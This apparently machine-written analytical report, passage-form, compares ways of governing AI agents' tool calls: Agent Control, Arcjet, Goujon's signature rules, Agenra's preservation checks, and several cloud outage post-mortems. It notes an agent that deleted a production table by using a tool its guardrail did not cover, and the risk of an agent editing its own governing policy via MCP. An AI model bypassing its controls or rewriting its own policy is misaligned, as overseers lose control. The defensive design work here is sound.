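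The possible actions are *deny*, *steer*, *warn*, *log* and *allow*. None of them pauses a call until a manager approves it, so the shop would have to build that step itself.

*Steer* returns guidance to the model and has it try again. Strands Agents demonstrates this with a bank's agent that emails monthly account summaries. The agent's first draft contains a full account number and a balance of $45,234.56. A steer control detects both and tells the agent to mask all but the last four digits of the account number and round the amounts. Two deny controls then check the call that sends the email, but they look for credentials and internal system data, not account numbers. The full account number therefore stays out of the email only if the agent writes a draft first, as its prompt instructs, and doesn't put the number back when it calls the email tool.

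In the same demonstration, a call that matches no deny control goes ahead, so the refund limit would apply only while its control is switched on and attached to the agent. Switching that control off would allow refunds of any size, whereas deleting the only `permit` rule in a Cedar policy would stop all refunds.

### How an edit reaches a running agent

Developers first have to connect each agent to the server, either by adding `@control()` above each function they want to check or by installing the Strands plug-in, which intercepts tool calls automatically. According to Strands Agents' *Agent Control*, the agent registers with the server when it starts and fetches its controls.

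When the agent is about to issue a refund, the software normally sends the call's details to the server, which evaluates the current controls and returns a decision. Developers can also configure agents to use a local cache. Galileo's co-founder Yash Sheth states that an edit applies from the next request (Sheth, in *Announcing Agent Control*). This fits agents that query the server each time, but an agent with a cache would presumably keep the old limit until the cache refreshed. Sheth (2026), in *Meet Agent Control*, says updating a whole fleet takes "minutes". Before relying on Agent Control to cut the limit in an emergency, the shop should find out which agents use a cache and how often it refreshes.

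The check delays each call slightly. In the project's own test on a laptop, a typical evaluation took 36 milliseconds with one control and 63 with fifty. By default, a deny control blocks the call if it hits an error. If the server went down, all fifty agents would probably stop issuing refunds.

### Ownership, roles and records

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that Cisco planned to buy Galileo, and Lin, in *Splunk Observability + Galileo*, confirms that the purchase is complete. Cisco is adding Galileo's technology to Splunk, its monitoring business. Agent Control's code remains available under the Apache 2.0 licence, and Splunk also offers the system as part of its own product.

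Agent Control's README describes two kinds of access key, one for agents and one for administrators. When authentication is on, creating a control or attaching it to an agent requires an administrator key. The quick-start server runs without keys, which the developers call dangerous for real use, because anyone who can reach the server could change the refund limit. With only two kinds of key, an analyst who needs to lower the limit during a fraud alert gets a key that can also raise it.

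The README describes no approval step, version history or rollback. An earlier version of the README advertises "comprehensive audit trails", and Splunk's *Agent Control* advertises "audit-ready traces". But the events the README describes are a decision log, which records evaluations of controls rather than changes to them.

A team can keep its own change record by creating controls with a script, as in the README's example. If the script is in a repository and only the deployment pipeline has the administrator key, the team is using Agent Control for policy-as-code, much as it could with AWS's templates. It could restore an old control by running the earlier version of the script, provided the script replaces existing controls instead of adding to them.

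In Splunk's version, an employee fills in a form, saves the control and attaches it to an agent's data stream. The control takes effect immediately if the agent is running. The steps in Splunk's *Create a control* don't include approval by a second person. Attaching a control creates a copy, and later edits to the original don't change existing copies. If an analyst lowered the original's limit to $100 in an emergency, agents with existing copies would still allow refunds of up to $499.99.

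### Fifty agents and fifty tickets

Sheth's main argument for a central server is that without one, "a single policy update becomes fifty engineering tickets". This is fair if fifty agents each have their own copy of the rule in their code. But the number of tickets depends on the number of copies, and a company can keep a single copy with or without a live editor.

| Where the refund limit is | Edits | Agents to redeploy | Reviews |
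|---|---|---|---|
| In each agent's code | 50 | 50 | Up to 50 |
| In a code library that all the agents use | 1, plus 50 version updates | 50 | 1 or more |
| In a repository that supplies Open Policy Agent | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| In one control on an Agent Control server | 1 | 0 | 0, unless the shop adds one |
| In Splunk's copies of a control | Up to 50 | 0 | 0, unless the shop adds one |

The central server also needs engineering work in advance, because developers have to connect all fifty agents and cover any new tools they add. Sheth describes an agent at an unnamed Fortune 500 company that deleted a production database table. A guardrail in its code searched for the words "DROP TABLE", but the agent made the change through a different tool. The same guardrail on a central server would have failed too if it covered only the first tool. Once the staff knew what was happening, they had to take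 the agent offline. With a central server, they could have blocked the second tool from a dashboard instead, provided it was already connected.

Sheth's argument combines the delays from deploying agents and reviewing rules. In an invented example, writing an edit takes 10 minutes, a colleague's review takes three hours and deploying one agent takes 30 minutes. If a team updated fifty agents one at a time, the deployments alone would take 25 hours. With Open Policy Agent's default settings, the team could write and review one edit and have it in force everywhere in about three hours and 12 minutes. An unreviewed dashboard edit would take little more than 10 minutes.

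Most of the saving comes from moving the rule out of the agents' code. The dashboard also saves the three hours of review, but only because nobody reviews the edit. If it required a second person's approval, it would be about as slow as the repository. Fifty tickets are a good reason to keep rules in one place, but not to skip review.

Sheth, Strands Agents and Splunk give no measurements of how long policy changes took before or after a company adopted Agent Control. A company could collect them by recording when someone requested a change, when an editor finished writing it, when a reviewer approved it and when the last agent applied it. If most of the time passed between writing and approval, a new control server would help little unless the company also changed its review process.

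### A web editor with a version history

Arcjet, a security company, launched a product in September 2026 that combines live editing with stored versions. According to Help Net Security's *Arcjet brings security controls and audit trails to AI agents*, customers can create "versioned, immutable policies" in a web page, through an API, from the command line or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The policies use Rego and Open Policy Agent, and customers can add new ones without redeploying. One suggested use is setting acceptable refund amounts.

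*Immutable* means that nobody can alter a version after saving it. To raise the refund limit from 500 to 750, an employee would create a new version, and the old one would remain. A web editor can therefore keep a complete record of changes, which would let an investigator compare the two versions and let the shop restore the old one.

A saved version doesn't prove that a second person read it. Help Net Security describes approvals for an agent's actions, such as a large refund, not for changes to policies. Editing through MCP adds another risk, because agents use that protocol to reach their tools. An agent with suitable credentials could write the policy that governs it, so the shop should give those credentials only to people who are allowed to edit policies.

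### Two signatures to widen, one decision to restrict

Requiring approval for every live edit would slow the shop's response to a fraud alert. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, proposes treating the two directions of change differently. The book, a conceptual preprint, sets out AAM/5C, a model for letting AI agents operate a large organisation's computer systems. Goujon, a senior engineer at IBM France, reports no tests of the model.

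A Policy Engineer drafts any *permissive* change, such as raising a ceiling or allowing a new kind of action. Before it takes effect, a Policy Auditor and an Intent Architect, who sets the limits of the agents' autonomy, must both sign it. Nobody may draft and audit the same policy.

*Restrictive* changes, such as lowering a ceiling, apply at once. Either the architect or the auditor can make one alone and notify the others afterwards. Goujon limits these changes to settings already in the signed policy, so that people don't write new rules in a hurry. The engineer later adds the restriction to the policy itself, with the usual two signatures.

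Goujon justifies the rule by arguing that a refusal creates no new security risk. A refusal can still harm customers, and on a central server a faulty restriction reaches every agent as quickly as a good one. Goujon relies on monitoring to catch such effects. The rule does limit a dishonest signatory, who acting alone could block honest customers' refunds but couldn't authorise larger payments.

Goujon also explains how to undo a live change. Each policy version has an *epoch*, a number that only increases. To act, an agent needs a *token*, a short-lived signed permission linked to an epoch. The enforcement point rejects any token whose epoch is below a set minimum.

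Suppose epoch 48 has a $500 limit and epoch 49 mistakenly sets it to $7,500. To undo this, the shop publishes the $500 rule again as epoch 50 and raises the minimum to 50, which cancels all tokens issued under the wrong limit. If it brought back epoch 48 instead, it would have to lower the minimum to 48, and tokens from epoch 49 would be valid. The increasing number also stops an attacker from restoring an old signed policy, which the standard check on Open Policy Agent's bundles doesn't prevent.

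Goujon intends tokens to last less than a second, so few refunds would be affected. Cancellation matters more for *capability envelopes*, which let agents continue with lower-risk work when the policy engine is unavailable. Goujon doesn't allow envelopes for payments.

A rollback can widen permissions. Going from $7,500 back to $500 is a restriction, but if the faulty version also tightened a rule about flagged accounts, restoring the whole earlier policy would loosen that rule. The shop should compare the two versions before deciding how many signatures a rollback needs.

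### A wider permission that breaks a workflow

Permissive changes are harder to tell from restrictive ones when an agent can use a permission only a certain number of times. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language for such permissions and a way to check changes to them. Its first example is a task in which an agent may delete objects A and B once each.

| Policy | First permission | Second permission |
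|---|---|---|
| Old | One deletion of B | One deletion of A |
| New | One deletion of A or B | One deletion of A |

The engine checks the permissions in order and uses the first that fits and has a use left. Under the old policy, deleting A uses the second permission, which leaves the first for B. Under the new policy, which looks more generous, deleting A uses the first permission. The remaining one covers only A, so the engine blocks the deletion of B.

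| Deletions, in order | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | Both allowed | B refused |
| B, then A | Both allowed | Both allowed |
| A, then A | Second refused | Both allowed |

The wider permission has broken a legitimate workflow and allowed a forbidden one. Comparing single requests would miss the broken workflow, because an agent that hasn't used any permissions yet can still delete either object. A test that deleted B first would also pass.

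A better method of choosing permissions would solve this case but not every case. Suppose one permission covers A or B, another covers A or C, and each can be used once. The agent first deletes A. If the engine uses the first permission, a later deletion of B will fail, and if it uses the second, a later deletion of C will fail. To choose correctly, the engine would need information about what the agent was going to do next.

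Shivakumar and colleagues define a *preserving* revision as one that still allows every sequence of calls the old policy allowed, assuming the tools return the same results. A preserving revision can still be unsafe. For example, adding a second permission to delete A at the end of the old list would be preserving, but it would let the agent delete A twice.

To check a revision, their software tries to match the remaining uses under the old policy with those under the new one. It starts with both policies unused. The new policy must allow every call that the old policy allows, and the remaining uses must still match after each call. If this is true from every matched state, it is true for sequences of any length. The researchers prove the method correct in Lean. They also prove that some edits always preserve workflows, including raising a usage limit and adding a permission at the end of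 the list.

They tested the method on 51 revisions they had written themselves. The checker approved all 21 that preserved every workflow and none of the other 30, but this doesn't show how well it would do on the changes companies make. It also approved a change from Dyad, an open-source app builder, that raised a free-message quota from five to ten. However, Dyad restores quota after failed messages and resets it over time, and the researchers' model leaves out both.

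In Agenra's example, Goujon's rule would require two signatures for the widened permission, but the signatories would probably look for new dangers rather than lost workflows. They should therefore see the results of a preservation check before signing.

Reversing the edit is a bigger problem. Changing the first permission from "A or B" back to "B" allows the agent to delete B after A, which the wider policy refused. One person could apply this change immediately because it looks like a restriction. In this example it restores a legitimate workflow, but in another policy the newly allowed sequence could be harmful. Narrowing a permission can allow something new unless the engine judges each call separately.

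Lowering a usage limit avoids this problem. Since raising a limit preserves every workflow, lowering it can't allow a sequence that the engine previously refused. The same is true of removing a permission, which amounts to lowering its limit to zero. For other edits, the shop could run the preservation check with the two policies swapped. If the old policy allows everything the new one does, the edit is a restriction. But the check assumes that an agent starts its task with no permissions used, and a live edit can arrive halfway through. The shop could apply such edits only to new tasks, unless waiting would defeat their purpose.

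### Applying the rule to $750 and $100

Under Goujon's rule, raising the refund limit to $750 needs two signatures. If the shop's policy is a single rule with no usage limits, the increase preserves every workflow, and the signers can focus on whether $750 is the right limit.

They would have more to check if each order allowed one refund under $500 and a separate one of $500 to $749.99 for a large appliance. Suppose someone raises the first limit to $750. A $620 refund for a dishwasher now uses the first permission, so the engine blocks a later refund of the $30 delivery charge, because the second permission covers only large refunds. However, the agent could pay the $620 twice, once under each permission. This example is adapted from Agenra's, which uses deletions instead of refunds.

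The cut to $100 needs only one person's decision, but the signed policy has to include a way to make it. The shop could add an emergency ceiling to its Rego rule:

```rego
decision := {"decision": "allow"} if {
    input.tool.name == "issue_refund"
    input.args.amount < data.signed.refund_limit
    input.args.amount < data.emergency.refund_ceiling
}
```

A refund has to be below both the signed limit, which is in the reviewed bundle, and the emergency ceiling, which an authorised analyst can change on the live engine. Normally the ceiling is very high and has no effect. During the alert, the analyst sets it to 100. If the analyst typed 7500 by mistake, the ceiling would fail to stop the fraud, but the signed limit of $500 would still apply. If the ceiling were missing, the rule would refuse all refunds. As with any limit stored as editable data, the shop would have to record changes to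 the ceiling separately.

In Agent Control, the analyst could lower the refund limit by adding a second control that denies refunds of $100 or more. But the administrator key needed to add it also lets the analyst switch off the reviewed control. To enforce Goujon's rule, the shop would have to keep that key in a small tool of its own that lets one person add a deny control but requires a second approval for any other change. With Splunk's version, the tool would also have to attach the new control to every agent's stream.

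When the alert ends, raising the limit from $100 back to $500 is a permissive change, so it needs two signatures even though both signatories have approved $500 before. If one person could lift the emergency ceiling, the signed limit would still apply, but an attacker who took over that person's account could end the cut while the fraud continued. The main downside of waiting for a second signature is that honest customers get their refunds later.

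## The Google Cloud outage of June 2025 and policy changes that spread in seconds

A central server that updates fifty agents at once can break them all with one faulty policy. On 12 June 2025, a faulty policy record spread through Google Cloud within seconds. For about three hours, customers around the world got errors from dozens of Google products, including Gmail and the system that controls who may use each cloud resource.

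Google published an incident report the next day. Ventrata, a company whose checkout the outage disrupted, reproduced the report in full on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). The program that failed, Service Control, checks each request against the rules before a Google service acts on it, much as a policy engine does for an agent.

### One blank record

Service Control runs separately in each of Google's regions, and each instance reads its rules from a regional database. These rules include customers' *quotas*, which cap how much of a service they may use. Google manages quotas globally, so it copies every change to all the regional databases almost instantly.

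On 29 May, Google added extra quota checks to Service Control, releasing the code one region at a time. The code ran only when a policy called for those checks, and no policy did for two weeks. On 12 June, an automated update added a policy with "unintended blank fields".

When Service Control reached the new code, it tried to use a missing value. The code didn't handle this case, so the whole program crashed. It restarted, read the same record and crashed again. Customers whose own policies were fine also lost service, because the crash stopped every check, not just the new one.

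| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 May | Google begins releasing the new code |
| 12 June, about 10:45 Pacific time | The faulty record enters the database and reaches every region within seconds |
| Within 2 minutes | Engineers start investigating |
| Within 10 minutes | They find the cause and start preparing a bypass |
| About 25 minutes | The bypass is ready |
| Within 40 minutes | The bypass is in place, and smaller regions start to recover |
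| About 1 hour | Google posts its first public notice |
| Up to 2 hours 40 minutes | Service Control recovers in us-central1, the slowest region |

The bypass was a "red button", a switch that engineers had included with the new code to turn off the extra checks. It worked, but it took 40 minutes to put in place, while the faulty record had spread in seconds. The public notice came late because the outage had also taken down the infrastructure behind Google's status page.

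Many customers waited longer than 40 minutes for service to recover. According to Google's preliminary report, preserved in *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) by the outage-tracking service Pingoru, every region except us-central1 had recovered by 12:48, and the main incident ended at 13:49. One of Google's AI services had problems until 18:18. GitLab's software-development platform was disrupted for 2 hours and 56 minutes, according to the company's *Incident Review* (2025).

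Recovery was delayed in us-central1 because so many copies of Service Control restarted and read the database at once that they overloaded it. The usual safeguard is *randomised exponential backoff*, in which each program waits a random time before trying again and roughly doubles the wait after every failure. Service Control didn't have it, so engineers had to restart the copies gradually and send some of the traffic to other databases. A company with many policy engines could overload its rule server in the same way if the engines all crashed and restarted together.

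### Why the staged release missed the fault

Releasing software region by region limits the damage only if the fault appears during the release. This fault required both the new code and a record with blank fields. No such record existed during the release, so each region looked healthy and Google moved on to the next. By the time one appeared, the new code was already in every region.

Microsoft may have had a similar problem in November 2026, when an outage disrupted Outlook and Teams. *Global outage* (Umeh, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company blamed a fault from an earlier network upgrade that surfaced only after a later change. Microsoft hadn't published its detailed report by mid-November.

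Four checks could have stopped or contained the Google outage:

- *Schema validation* compares a record with a list of required fields before storing it. It would have rejected the blank fields, provided somebody had marked them as required. A developer who never imagined a blank field might not have done so.
- *Safe handling of bad data* would have let Service Control log the problem and skip the record or use an earlier version. At worst, one policy would have been out of date.
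- *Staged data rollout* would have sent the record to one region first. Engineers were investigating within two minutes of the crashes, so even a ten-minute pause would probably have confined the outage to that region.
- A *feature flag* keeps new code switched off until someone enables it for a particular group of users. Google enables features for its own internal projects first, and its report claims that a flag would have exposed the fault in staging.

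The claim about the flag holds only if the tests in those internal projects would have included a blank record. If they had used only complete records, the new checks would have passed, Google would have turned the feature on everywhere, and a blank record would have caused the same outage later.

Google promised all four kinds of protection, along with randomised backoff and monitoring that keeps working when its cloud fails. It plans to spread replicated data in steps, even where the business wants all regions to match almost instantly. It also froze all changes to Service Control and all manual policy updates until the repairs were complete. A freeze is sensible after a crash, but a policy freeze at the refund shop would need an exception for emergency cuts.

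### Four more changes that skipped the checks on code

CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, runs on customers' computers and looks for signs of attack. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two routes for updates. New versions of the program went through automated and manual tests, then reached the company's own computers, early adopters and finally everyone else. Customers could stay one or two versions behind. Engineers created new detection rules in an editing interface, and these rules had to pass an automatic validator but skipped those stages.

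On 19 July 2024, one of these rules made Falcon try to read the 21st value in a list of only 20, which crashed Windows. The mismatch had been in the program since February, but every earlier rule had a wildcard in the 21st position, so Falcon had never read that value. The tests had never made it do so either. The validator was also written for 21 values, so it approved the rule.

CrowdStrike withdrew the rule after 78 minutes, but this didn't fix computers that had already crashed. Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines were online. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) stresses that the update was "configuration data" and "not code". This is accurate, but the data determined which part of the code ran.

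Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had two outages of this kind within three weeks. According to Cloudflare (2025), the first, on 18 November 2025, started with an access-control change that made some database permissions more explicit. The change caused an existing query to return duplicate entries, and the query's output went into a list of traits that Cloudflare uses to recognise bots.

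The list normally had about 60 traits. Cloudflare's software reserved space for 200 and crashed when the duplicates took the list over that limit. The company rebuilt the list every five minutes and sent it to its whole network. It was applying the permission change to the database gradually, so good and bad lists alternated and the network kept recovering and failing. Engineers at first suspected an attack, and they took about three hours to get most traffic flowing.

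The second outage, on 5 December, began with an urgent change to let Cloudflare inspect larger requests and block attacks on a flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Cloudflare (2025) reports that it released this change gradually. An internal test tool couldn't handle the larger requests, so engineers turned it off through a separate system that updates every server within seconds. This triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years because nobody had used the off switch on that type of rule before. Sites accounting for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic failed for about 25 minutes.

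Cloudflare therefore handled the urgent change carefully but rushed to turn off the test tool, which could have waited. Its engineers thought that turning it off couldn't affect customers.

The case closest to an agent policy involves the service that applies safety filters to Google's Gemini models. On 27 February 2026, a configuration change made the service fail on certain requests and lose capacity. Google Cloud (2026) reports that customers received errors for 1 hour and 58 minutes, including in Google's products for building customer-service agents. An alarm alerted engineers after 17 minutes, and they restored the earlier configuration and added capacity.

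| Incident | What the company treated as code | What it treated as data | Checks the data skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, June 2025 | The new quota checks | A policy record | Rejection of blank fields, gradual release |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | The Falcon program | Detection rules | A test of each new rule in Falcon itself, gradual release |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | The software that routes traffic | The list of bot traits | A size check before distribution, gradual release |
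| Cloudflare, December 2025 | The software that routes traffic | The setting that turned off a test tool | A trial on that type of rule, gradual release |
| Gemini, February 2026 | The safety-filtering software | A configuration change | Mandatory validation, which Google added afterwards |

Google's report on the Gemini incident doesn't explain what the change was meant to do or whether engineers released it in stages, so the last row is less certain than the others.

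CrowdStrike now sends new rules to progressively larger groups of computers and lets customers choose when to receive them. Cloudflare built a system called Snapstone, which releases configuration changes gradually and reverses them automatically if errors increase. In May 2026, Cloudflare reported that most of its internal configuration changes no longer reach the whole network at once.

The refund shop would get similar protection by sending each new bundle to one policy engine first. The check Open Policy Agent runs when it loads a bundle isn't enough, because CrowdStrike's rule and Google's record both loaded normally, then crashed the software when it used them.

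### What should happen when the check fails

A system *fails open* if it lets requests through when a check isn't working, and *fails closed* if it blocks them. In June 2025, Google's services in effect failed closed. Google now plans to split Service Control into separate modules that fail open.

Failing open is reasonable for quotas. If the quota check stops for an hour, some customers will use more than their share, and Google can deal with that later. But Google's report describes Service Control as part of the system that also makes sure requests are authorised. If the authorisation check failed open, strangers could read customers' data. The report doesn't list which checks will fail open.

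Cloudflare chose a third option, which it calls *fail stale*. Its software now keeps using the last configuration that worked if it can't read a new one. If there is no earlier configuration, each product either fails open or fails closed, depending on which does less harm.

Failing open can still disrupt service. During Cloudflare's November outage, an older version of its software kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so sites with rules against bots blocked large numbers of real people. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025) records a separate incident in July 2025, when part of Google's network lost contact with its control system and failed open. This caused no problems at first, but about ten minutes later a change in the network sent traffic along poor routes, which caused congestion and lost data.

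The refund shop could choose a failure mode for each tool. Delivery-date lookups could fail open if the order system still verified the customer. Refunds should fail closed, since a wrong refusal is easier to correct than a wrong payment. Failing stale works for refunds on an ordinary day, but not during an emergency cut.

### How far the comparison with agent policies goes

Google's preliminary report attributes the June 2025 outage to an "invalid automated quota update", so no operations manager entered a wrong number by hand. A program also generated Cloudflare's list of bot traits, while specialists at CrowdStrike wrote its detection rules. These outages therefore provide no evidence about whether security or legal staff make more mistakes than developers. Requiring a second person's approval might not have helped. CrowdStrike's own validator accepted the rule, and a reviewer would have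 needed to know about a mismatch elsewhere in the program to catch the problem.

All five incidents also kept customers from using services they were entitled to, but none of the companies reported that the faulty change had given anyone too much access. Outages are easy to notice because error counts rise within minutes. A wrongly widened permission produces successful requests, so automatic monitoring for errors wouldn't flag the change.

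Suppose the shop mistakenly raises its refund limit to $7,500 and sends the change to one of ten engines first. If customers request five refunds above $750 a day, spread evenly over the engines, that engine receives one every two days on average and has about a 2% chance of receiving one in the first hour. It would refuse fewer refunds, so its error rate would fall slightly and the rollout would continue.

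A staged rollout of permissions needs different measurements, such as the total amount refunded and the number of decisions that differ from the old rule. It should also run long enough to include some unusual requests, or replay old ones. The comparison tools described earlier work better for this because they examine all possible requests, though they can't show whether a rule will crash the engine.

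Five outages also don't show that fast changes usually fail, because companies publish reports about the changes that broke something. Cloudflare's customers constantly change their own settings, which reach most of its servers within seconds, and no report lists how many of those changes succeed.

### When waiting costs more

Cloudflare sends out new lists of bot traits quickly because attackers change their methods quickly, and CrowdStrike sent out detection rules rapidly for the same reason. An agent that has started making harmful calls also calls for an urgent response, since it can make hundreds more while a new rule spreads in stages.

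A gradual rollout costs the refund shop money while the fraud continues. Suppose fraudsters obtain ten refunds of $300 a minute, spread evenly over ten engines, and an analyst cuts the limit to $100. Changing the limit on all ten engines at once stops the losses of $3,000 a minute immediately. If the shop tries the new limit on one engine for ten minutes, then on five engines for another ten, it loses $42,000 before the rollout is complete. If it tries the limit on one engine for three minutes and then updates the rest, it loses $8,100.

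A three-minute trial can reveal a crash. Google's engineers were investigating within two minutes in June 2025, and Cloudflare's automatic systems detected both of its outages in about three. The Gemini alarm took 17 minutes, so a short trial would have missed that fault. A problem may also take longer to appear on a single engine, which handles less traffic than a global network.

The shop can skip the trial and make an emergency cut everywhere at once if refunds fail closed, because a rule that crashed the engines would then stop all refunds, including the fraudulent ones. If refunds fail open, a faulty cut could remove the limit altogether. Raising the limit can wait for a staged rollout, just as it can wait for the second signature in Goujon's proposal.

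Companies also use fast changes to end outages. On 18 November, Cloudflare's engineers sent an older list of bot traits to the whole network within six minutes of testing it. Google would have benefited from a faster way to deploy its red button. Cloudflare nevertheless concluded in *Code Orange*, the plan it published after the December outage, that near-instant changes are often useful but rarely necessary.

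An emergency switch needs testing as much as the rules it overrides. Cloudflare's engineers followed their standard procedure on 5 December and had used the same switch successfully before, but never on that type of rule. The refund shop should try its emergency switch on a test system with each type of refund rule, and again whenever the rules change.

Staff must also be able to reach the switch. In both outages, Cloudflare's own security systems kept some employees from reaching the tools they needed. During the November outage, many customers also couldn't log in to change their settings, because the login page relied on a Cloudflare service that had failed. The company has since built backup access to 18 important internal services, and more than 200 employees practised using it in April 2026. If the shop's staff log in to the policy console through the same gateway that checks the agents'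 calls, a faulty rule could stop them from logging in to remove it.
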